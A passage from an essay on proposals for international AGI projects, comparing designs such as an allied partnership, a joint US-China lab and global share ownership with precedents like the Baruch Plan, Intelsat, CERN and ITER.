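Belfield's proposal, a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, would give the allies even less formal power. Its members might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan. Belfield thinks the American government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting everyone else. The allies' main protection would be their ability to withdraw.

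Companies would design the chips, build the data centres and develop the models, much as one lead contractor and many subcontractors build the F-35 fighter. Governments would help pay for the work and provide land, energy and security. People in member countries could use the finished model online, or the partnership could send the model's weights to licensed companies and agencies to adapt for local use. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends fuel to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it.

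The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and use them to train a pilot model. If that went well, it would do the same with the generation after. It would then absorb the remaining private and national projects in member countries, because manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else. Other developers could still compete legally, but they would always be a generation behind, since they could buy chips only once the partnership had moved on to better ones. Belfield expects each stage to take one or two years, so the race among allied companies could continue for two to four years after the partnership began.

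The case for pooling resources depends on cost. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. That would take hundreds of billions of dollars and as much electricity as a city of a million people uses, so only governments and the largest technology companies could compete. Belfield rates an allied project above a private or national one for legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostile competition, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It ranks second to a national project for security and last for feasibility.

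Belfield considers the risk of espionage too great to include China. The partnership would try to reassure China with inspections and information about training runs, while export controls kept it from getting the best chips. Such controls have so far left the best Chinese open-weight model only about three months behind, but Washington has loosened them, so this is an imperfect test of strict controls. Belfield points out that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms made computing power less important.

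### Restricting only the most dangerous AI

A ban on all large models would also stop people from building systems that could help them cope with AGI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill criticises earlier proposals, including his own, for overlooking this. He recommends holding back the most dangerous capabilities while speeding up useful ones.

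Under this plan, the project would have a monopoly only on training that exceeded a compute threshold and aimed at certain abilities. The most important of these abilities are machine-learning research and chip design, because automating them could set off an intelligence explosion. The monopoly would also cover AI that could produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

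Companies could develop anything else. They might need permission for each large training run, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. A looser version would require no permission but make it a crime to build a prohibited system. The project could test models at intervals during training or station supervisors inside the company. Since very few companies can afford such large runs, close supervision might be practical even without a precise definition of what is illegal, similar to how laws against fraud work.

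Governments would meanwhile encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, education and negotiation through grants, prizes and promises to buy successful products. Some of these systems would be valuable even if a rival had them. For example, the United States and China might both be better off if each had an AI that was good at finding treaties acceptable to both. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they could already use many advanced systems.

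MacAskill thinks companies would have little incentive to cheat, because they could make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. This may be too optimistic, because much AI research consists of writing software, and a model that is very good at programming will probably also help improve AI. The restriction could therefore affect coding models, which are among the industry's most valuable products. Anthropic's engineers already rely on its models for much of their work, so a project founded now would have to take away an ability that companies are using.

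Someone might also retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. Forethought acknowledges that these problems may be too hard to solve, but thinks the potential benefits are large enough to justify slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities.

### Joint laboratories without a ban

Many people call their proposal a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but the name gives little information about the plan. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sets out one such vision and lists choices its designers would have to make, such as whether to replace existing AI development or work alongside it, how to build on private industry and how to sell what the project developed. These choices could lead to very different results, and Brundage doubts whether the name is worth keeping.

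In Europe, the idea is largely about gaining influence. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, subtitled its 2024 report on a CERN for AI *The EU's Seat at the Table*. Belfield mentions reports from the same year that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, with CERN as an explicit inspiration. A European laboratory could be useful to its members, but it would give American and Chinese companies no reason to shut down.

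The same is true of plans that cover more countries. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies outside the two leading countries, build advanced models together. Otherwise, they may have to either depend on foreign AI, which others could use to coerce them, or fall behind. *A Blueprint* also makes the commercial argument that industries such as finance and health care need AI they can control and rely on, and that countries with strong data protection and stable legal systems may be well placed to supply it.

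Public AI (2025) proposes a similar laboratory with public and private owners, modelled on Airbus. It observes that Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and others are spending billions separately with little effect at the frontier.

A joint laboratory would find it hard to catch up. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries combined. The laboratory would probably do better by specialising in reliable products than by trying to reach AGI first.

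A joint American and Chinese laboratory would start from a much stronger position. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests merging a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek". It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and the two governments would give it their AI funding and the world's largest supply of computing power.

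Their argument begins with two differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Countries that give up missiles can spend the money on something better, but countries that give up AI lose new medicines and economic growth, so it is hard to persuade them to give it up. A country can also give a rival a copy of its best model at almost no cost, which is impossible with missiles. If both countries always had the same model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

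Sharing models would require trust, because either government might share an old model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries build the best model together. Each would receive a version adapted to its own politics and values, and they would split the computing power for running the model roughly equally. The informal exchange of secrets between researchers, which worries competing companies, would help keep the two countries level.

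Goldstein and Salib do not propose banning other laboratories, so their plan depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Anthropic, which had the strongest public model in December 2026. If an outside company overtook the joint laboratory, its home country would have a lead again, and the other country would have a strong reason to revive its own project.

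If the division of computing power covered all AI computing capacity, the United States would also have to hand over 40% of its share, or China would have to expand its own capacity to five times its present size. The plan would protect the two countries from each other but give no other country a vote, so for India or Brazil, two governments would control the most powerful AI in the world instead of one.

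### Shares instead of a new organisation

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that governments leave AGI to companies and let people all over the world own those companies. Bostrom, a philosopher who also co-wrote the model of an AI race described earlier, regards this as an improved version of the present system. He offers it as an option for comparison and says he does not have great confidence in it.

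In Bostrom's example, an American company sells shares to individuals, investment funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States. A single country might be able to buy up to 20%. The American government could still regulate the company, block unsafe products and stop it from developing more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Placing some data centres abroad would make these promises harder to break. He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several.

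The model's main attraction is that most of it already exists. By contrast, a treaty can take years to negotiate, and a new organisation would have to prove it could keep up with companies. Governments would also have to find a huge amount of money that private investors are already willing to provide. Existing AI companies would probably resist a project designed to replace them, whereas wider share ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company.

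Bostrom thinks secrecy would be especially difficult for a CERN-like AGI project, which might employ people from all over the world, some of them under diplomatic protection. Theft is a much smaller concern at CERN itself, because nobody could use its measurements of subatomic particles to gain global power.

He also thinks American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, even if the owner is foreign. This protection isn't absolute, since the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during emergencies.

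But compensation does not restore control, as Bostrom's own example of a broken treaty shows. The United States promised the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them less than ten years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. A foreign government that lost its say over superintelligence might also find money an inadequate substitute.

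The model is fairer than a national project in one respect, because anyone with savings and access to a stock market could buy shares in a company, while an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. Bostrom compares the inequality of the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.96 for an American national project and about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. He accepts that a project run by all countries could be more inclusive than either, but doubts that powerful governments would agree to it.

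These figures are a better guide to who would profit than to who would hold power. Bostrom suggests that ordinary shares could carry one vote each and founders' shares 1,000. If 1% of the shares were founders' shares and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. But existing owners have little reason to share that preference, and he lists loss of control among the reasons AI companies have avoided the stock market.

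One reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Another reader replied that governments could reduce their windfall with higher taxes. However, taxes close to 100% would amount to the confiscation the model is supposed to prevent.

Bostrom's case is weaker against Forethought's version of Intelsat than against the original. He counts the participation of private investors as a major advantage of his proposal over an Intelsat-like project. Under Forethought's design, the project would also sell them non-voting shares and would hire existing companies to do the work. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments or shareholders should have the final say.

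### Ending the race or joining it

The table compares the designs as their authors describe them. The last column assumes that each one works as intended.

| Design | Members | Who does the research | What outsiders may do | Who benefits | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Its own scientists | Train models up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | All members | Ends it if every capable state takes part |
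| CIGI's joint laboratory | A core group, later all states | An international laboratory | Develop AI below the very high-risk level | All countries, through further agreements | Ends it if every capable state takes part |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can join, including China | Companies under contract | Train models up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or more with permission | Investors and countries in good standing | Ends it if China accepts the terms |
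| Belfield's partnership | The United States and its allies | Companies working with governments | Whatever their chips allow | Members, above all the United States | Ends it among allies after some years; China may continue |
| Most versions of CERN for AI | Often European countries | A joint laboratory | Anything | Mainly members | Adds a competitor |
| Bridge-power and Airbus-style laboratories | Mid-sized economies | A public-private laboratory | Anything | Members and customers | Adds a competitor |
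| Joint US-China laboratory | The United States and China | A merger of two companies | Anything | The two countries, about equally | Eases rivalry between the two states while the laboratory stays ahead |
| Open Global Investment | No member states; shareholders anywhere | One or more companies | Whatever governments permit | Shareholders, and countries that tax them | Reduces the motive to race |

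In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader of a race takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close behind. A laboratory run by mid-sized countries would add little danger if it stayed well behind. If it caught up, the race would become more dangerous, but other countries would gain an alternative supplier, and Washington or Beijing would find it harder to dictate terms to them. Such a project can therefore make dictatorship less likely while making it more likely that someone loses control of AI.

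Shared ownership could make a race safer without ending it. If Chinese investors owned a fifth of the leading American company, China would lose less if that company won. In the model, this reduces enmity, which increases safety for any given lead. The laboratory Goldstein and Salib propose would have a similar effect on the two governments as long as it remained the best. Bostrom admits that shares alone would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though those rivals might hurry less.

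A ban on other AGI projects could be combined with any kind of organisation. Bostrom points out that if the United States, China and other capable countries were willing to close their national projects, they might also be willing to do so in favour of a company in which they could all invest. Governments could then have a monopoly without building an international laboratory. But China might give up its own AGI project for a laboratory it partly governed and still refuse to do so for an American company, however many shares it could buy.

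## What earlier international projects show

Governments have tried to share powerful or expensive technologies before. People who design AGI projects often cite four of these attempts: an American plan for atomic energy, a satellite organisation and two physics laboratories.

| Case | What the members would share | Who led | Time taken to agree | Who stayed out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
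| Baruch Plan | Uranium, dangerous nuclear plants and research on atomic explosives | The United States | No agreement after more than three years | The Soviet Union | Talks stopped in 1949 and the arms race continued |
| Intelsat | Satellites, profits and technical information | The United States | Two years for interim terms, then four for permanent ones | The Soviet Union | Global coverage in 1969, privatisation in 2001 |
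| CERN | Particle accelerators and their results | Western European governments | Just under three years | The United States and the Soviet Union | Still running |
| ITER | An experimental fusion reactor | No single state, though the European Union pays the most | 21 years | Most countries | Still under construction |

### The plan for atomic energy

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had to decide what to propose. The State Department asked a small group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the chairmen of the committee and the consultant group behind it.

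The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious first idea, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a government intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own could not recognise a method they had never heard of. Above all, countries that ran their own dangerous plants would suspect one another of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat.

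The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over uranium mining and run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. Countries could still operate research reactors and other safe facilities under licence. The Authority's monopoly on mining would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever they wanted it for. The scheme depended on the lucky fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction.

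The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a government that seized those in its territory would gain no great advantage over the others. They estimated that such a government would need at least a year after the seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war.

They wrongly assumed that the Authority could supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this was not possible. Forethought's plan to permit advanced AI that cannot do AI research could fail in the same way.

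### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also added punishments, which the consultants had not mentioned. In his speech of June 14, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that made a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the penalty.

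The order of the steps was at least as important as the penalties. A uranium survey that would reveal Soviet resources came early, while the United States would keep making bombs until the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn the Soviet Union's secrets and then abandon the process, giving up little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its technical progress and its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

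Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty coming into force, and would work out afterwards how to check compliance. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Soviet Union feared that the United States would in practice control the Authority, since it and its allies dominated the United Nations. It also feared that inspectors would locate targets for an attack.

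The Soviet position shifted a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Holloway, 2020) examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, which show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection that November. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote changed nothing because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), follows the talks through two more reports to their suspension in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

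### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The veto probably mattered little, although Baruch treated it as the central issue. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help them. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch exaggerated its importance so much in public that it became hard to compromise.

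A more basic problem was that each government wanted the bomb. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. According to the US Department of Energy's history, *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The United States, meanwhile, was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

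American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to catch up. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated three or four years, and it took four. If Groves had been right, refusing to compromise would have been much less harmful. A government that overestimates its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

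Even two willing governments would have had trouble with inspection. The Americans needed to see enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret programme, but that much access would have exposed Soviet weaknesses and military sites. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have satisfied both sides. They conclude that the plan had several problems, each sufficient to make it fail, so removing one would not have saved it. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. Success might have required rough military equality between the two countries, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

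They are nevertheless amazed that the idea got so far. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had officially offered to give them up under certain conditions. The horror of the weapon, a recent world war and a well-organised movement of scientists had made radical proposals respectable. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, lost interest in international control once they could not get it on their own terms.

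In 1949 the American military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed threatening the Soviet Union with atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals also favoured preventive war. Nobody acted on these proposals, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to drop them. But the proposals show how someone who believes only a monopoly can keep the world safe may come to see a refusal to join it as a reason for war.

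The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts. The agency inspects national nuclear programmes instead of owning them, which is close to the arrangement that the consultants had rejected. Signore Galilei concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. That seems right, but the arrangement was also less ambitious, and France and China both tested their first bombs after the agency opened.

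### How Intelsat began

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is the most encouraging precedent. The United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite system alone, but it decided to share the system before any other country had pressed it much to do so. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why.

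The most likely alternative was a monopoly run by AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international telephone calls. AT&T was prepared to build a global satellite system on its own, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. But its satellites would have moved across the sky, so each country would have needed expensive ground stations to follow them. Most of the profitable traffic was between America and Europe, and AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else.

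President Kennedy's administration wanted to reach poorer countries, partly to keep them from becoming communist. It therefore preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. The armed forces liked them for the same reason. Officials also wanted a quick success in the space race, which the Soviet Union was winning. Imposing an American system on the world would have been poor propaganda. In Cochetti's account (2024), Intelsat helped the United States present itself as the sharing superpower and the Soviet Union as the selfish one. The United States also had a practical reason to share the system, because other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to set aside radio frequencies.

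In August 1962 the Communications Satellite Act created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The president appointed three of its directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements founding Intelsat.

The countries agreed quickly because the United States kept the negotiations small. It bypassed the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted terms that favoured the United States, on condition that everyone would negotiate a permanent agreement later.

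### How Intelsat divided power

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico counted, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. That share would shrink as countries joined, but new members could never have more than 17% of the votes between them, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%. (These figures do not quite fit together, because a 17% cut would take 60.1% down to 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would fit.)

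The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes to get its way. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European votes. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches. Those three countries could then supply the votes without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

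COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first one went into orbit in 1965, and Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. By then more than 60 countries had joined, according to the University of Otago.

Negotiations for the permanent agreement began that year, and the agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40%, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over several years, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the interim terms had not allowed. The United States had promised to renegotiate from a position of strength and then accepted a large loss of power.

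This is good evidence that a dominant state can keep such a promise, but this one was not very hard to keep. The United States cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite and which countries it would serve, and had already got its way on those. It also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it would probably have lost the power it gave up anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make a similar concession over AGI if its dominance is growing.

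### Rivals and the end of Intelsat

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik's founding agreement stressed respect for the sovereignty and equality of states, in contrast to Intelsat's weighted votes. But Intersputnik remained tiny. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, and Soviet technology was well behind. Pelton (2025), who saw some of the early satellites in a Russian museum, describes them as clunky.

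Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, mainly because few others could build a competing system. It lost the monopoly as others learned how, with regional satellite systems taking business from it in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables taking more in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules required uniform prices, poorer countries got the same cuts. After the Cold War, rich countries became less interested in paying for poorer countries' lower prices, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

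### CERN and ITER

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, shows how well countries can cooperate when they have little to fight over. European physicists wanted accelerators that none of their countries could easily afford alone. Governments began formal discussions in December 1951, and a convention among twelve states came into force in September 1954. Richer members pay more, but each state has one vote on the governing council.

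CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. An AGI project could also promise to avoid military work, but AGI would have obvious military uses, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of a monopoly. Neither superpower joined CERN, and in 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a similar institute at Dubna. Having a second laboratory did no harm, because discovering particles does not make the world more dangerous.

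CERN is also slow and cheap by the standards of AI. Its members approved its biggest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. A laboratory that took 14 years to build its main equipment would miss many generations of AI models. Forethought forecasts that a single training run will cost a trillion dollars, which would fund CERN at its present budget for several hundred years.

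ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has a membership much closer to that of a global AGI project. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, but the members did not sign the final agreement until 2006, and the United States left for several years in between. The members originally planned to switch the reactor on in 2016. Under a schedule announced in 2024, research is due to start in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

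Part of the trouble is that members supply most of the reactor as finished parts, because each wants its own companies to gain the experience. Engineers then have to fit together components made all over the world. An AGI project might face similar demands to divide chips, data centres and research teams among its members.

Rivals can tolerate all this because nobody expects to lose a war by getting fusion power late. Russia and the United States have both remained members throughout the war in Ukraine. Slowness might even be welcome in an AGI project with a real monopoly, but if outsiders could still build AGI, a project as slow as ITER would lose to them.

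### How closely AGI resembles these cases

The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the interim Intelsat agreement of 1964 both left the United States with most of the power. European countries accepted the Intelsat agreement because they had no better alternative, while the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it could build its own bomb. Many of America's allies are now in roughly the position Europe was in in 1964. China is close behind the leading American developers, so its position is much more like that of the Soviet Union in 1946. A voting system modelled on Intelsat's may therefore work for a coalition but be useless for bringing in China, the country whose absence matters most.

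But allies have more to bargain with now than they did in the 1960s. The United States depends on its partners for advanced AI chips, whereas it did not depend on other countries for satellite technology. Forethought thinks this makes an agreement more valuable to the United States but could also slow the negotiations, because the allies can hold out for better terms.

The balance between the United States and China is in some ways more promising than the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. The Baruch Plan was hard to design partly because only the United States had the bomb, so any sequence of steps left one side exposed. Two countries with similar AI could take the same steps at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about each other and have fewer directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, although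 they wrote this in 2021.

Most of the technical differences between AGI and nuclear technology make AGI harder to control. Advanced chips could be the equivalent of uranium, a scarce material that every dangerous project needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required. The backup plan of 1946 would also work less well for AGI, because a government that seized a nuclear plant would be seen doing it and would then need a year to benefit, while someone who copied model weights might go unnoticed and could start using them the same day. Spreading data centres among members would prevent any one of them from seizing everything, but it would also give thieves more places to steal from.

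Fear of AI may also be weaker than fear of nuclear weapons was, because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI remain theoretical and can sound far-fetched. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but AI has no obvious point at which a government would decide it had enough. A treaty would therefore have to restrain countries that always saw some advantage in going further.

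Private companies are another obstacle that the earlier projects mostly avoided. Governments owned the early nuclear industry and paid for much of the research on satellites, and the US government controlled all the rockets in the West that could launch them. The 1962 Act set a precedent for overruling a powerful company by stopping AT&T from dominating a new market, but AT&T had not yet built its global system. AI companies already own most of the chips and sell their models to hundreds of millions of people.

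The money at stake could help or hurt a global AGI project. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more than that. Even a small share might therefore persuade a country to join, but the strongest member would also have more reason to keep everything for itself.

### What four cases can prove

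Intelsat shows that governments can jointly build an important commercial technology under American leadership, but not how often such projects succeed. Forethought was looking for a feasible model, so it chose a project that had worked. Estimating the odds would also require counting the joint projects that collapsed early or were proposed but never started, and nobody has compiled a list of those.

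The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence in the other direction. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They also think the failure was overdetermined, and if the plan had several fatal problems, we cannot tell from its collapse which of them would have been fatal alone. For instance, an AGI proposal that kept the veto would avoid one Soviet objection, but we do not know whether avoiding it would have made any difference to the Baruch Plan.

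They recommend paying more attention to how people reasoned and bargained than to the final result. Designers can draw three lessons from that history. A government with its own programme will look closely at who has to reveal or surrender something first. The leading country may misjudge how long its lead will last. And a promise to share power later is easiest to believe when the country making it expects to need its partners.

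There is much less evidence that an international project can remain exclusive. None of the four projects stopped a capable and determined outsider from building its own version. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, satellite network and physics institute, and only the bomb was a disaster for the plan it had declined to join. A Chinese AGI project outside an American-led coalition would be much more like the bomb than the satellite network or the institute.

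## Whether governments and AI companies would agree

A government will join a global AGI project if it expects to do better inside it than outside. The country most likely to build AGI alone, which as of December 2026 is the United States, therefore has the least reason to join and the most influence over the terms.

The table is based on a project like Forethought's, in which members give up the largest training runs and the United States holds a majority of the votes.

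| Party | What it would gain | What it would give up | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips | Sole control of major decisions | To build AGI alone |
| China | A share of the results and some protection from American dominance | Its own AGI programme | To race, or to withhold rare earths |
| Allies in the chip supply chain | Votes, profits and advanced chips | Independent training of the largest models, and some sales to China | To withhold chips and chip-making machines |
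| Other states | Access to models and a small share of the profits | The right to train very large models, which few could afford anyway | To close their markets or side with China |
| AI companies | Contracts and larger training runs | Ownership of AGI and most of the profit from it | To fight the plan in Congress and the courts |

### Why the United States might join

Chips are probably the strongest incentive on Forethought's list. Partner countries could give American buyers priority for the best chips, or sell those chips only to the project. They could also persuade the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC to expand, along with ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But American companies already buy a great deal from both, so the project would mainly offer certainty of supply during a shortage.

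Partners would also pay a small part of the cost. The eight founding allies would together hold 15% of the equity and the United States would hold 52%, and each would invest in proportion. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing. If those countries paid nothing for it, the eight allies would pay about a sixth of the total. For a training run costing $1 trillion, they would pay $167 billion and the United States would still pay $578 billion. American investors might well put up the allies' share instead, without requiring the United States to give foreign governments a veto over major decisions.

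Forethought also expects a joint project to attract better researchers. Foreign researchers may not want to help the United States dominate their countries, and some of the best Americans may be reluctant to work on a government project or accept its security rules. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many would refuse.

The last incentive is that foreign partners would make it harder for any single actor to gain too much power. Many Americans might welcome that, but the president, who would have to sign the treaty, might see it as a drawback.

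How much these considerations matter depends on what American leaders expect from AI. MacAskill describes two scenarios. In the first, they think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, and sharing the cost is a relatively large part of a joint project's appeal. In the second, they think an intelligence explosion is a real possibility and the economy might start doubling every year. They would then accept much larger costs, and other countries might make much more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second scenario, but that the first scenario is more likely to happen.

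In the second scenario, however, a president who believed that superintelligence was close, and that it would let its owner dominate the world, would have a strong reason not to share it with potential partners.

### What other countries could threaten

The most serious threat on Forethought's list is to stop supplying chips and the machines that make them. An embargo would work slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running, so it would have to begin well before AGI, when allied leaders are least likely to think it worthwhile. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and most of the countries in the supply chain rely on American protection. Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, but it relies on that protection the most, and Forethought's plan leaves it out of the founding group.

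Several other threats look weaker.

- Allies could supply China instead. That would strengthen a country that many of them fear more than the United States.
- They could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A democracy would find this hard to enforce against people who already live in California.
- They could refuse to buy American AI. The European Union has a large enough market for this to hurt, but the more useful AGI became, the more Europeans would harm themselves by doing without it.
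- They could build their own AGI, but they have very little of the computing power it would take.
- Some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. It is hard to imagine Canada or Japan doing this. China might, but a Chinese threat would be a reason to strike a bargain with China, and Forethought doesn't propose China as a founding member because it presumes that the United States would refuse.

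MacAskill accepts that many of these demands seem very unlikely today. Governments might behave very differently if they knew that AGI was close and that they risked total disempowerment. MacAskill also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little.

If the allies are only strong enough to win small concessions, they may also be too weak to enforce them once the United States has AGI. They would do better to form a bloc before negotiating with Washington, as Forethought recommends. They would have to do this while the United States still needed their machines.

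### China and the other states

China would have a good reason to join a project that prevented American dominance, but Forethought's version might not prevent it. China could buy shares as an ordinary member, but even if it bought every share on offer to newcomers, the United States could outvote everyone else on ordinary decisions. In return, China would have to abandon its own AI industry, whose best public model is about three months behind the leading American model.

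Each government also seems to think that its position will improve with time. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. Chinese commentators say that the United States asked for talks on AI because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, as Asia Times reports, and that export controls will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. At least one side must be wrong, as American officials were about the Soviet bomb, but a government that expects to be stronger next year has little reason to make concessions this year.

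The threat China has tested most is restricting exports of rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. It did this in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to normal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). None of America's allies has shown that it would use its control over chip-making machines in the same way.

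Most other states would give up little by joining or staying in good standing, since few of them could afford a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. They have little leverage, except that they could choose a different partner. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A country that already relied on Chinese models would lose less if an American-led coalition stopped trading AI with it.

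### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Sceptics of any agreement usually argue that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this is true. The paper is about a moratorium on superintelligence, but much of its reasoning also applies to a joint project.

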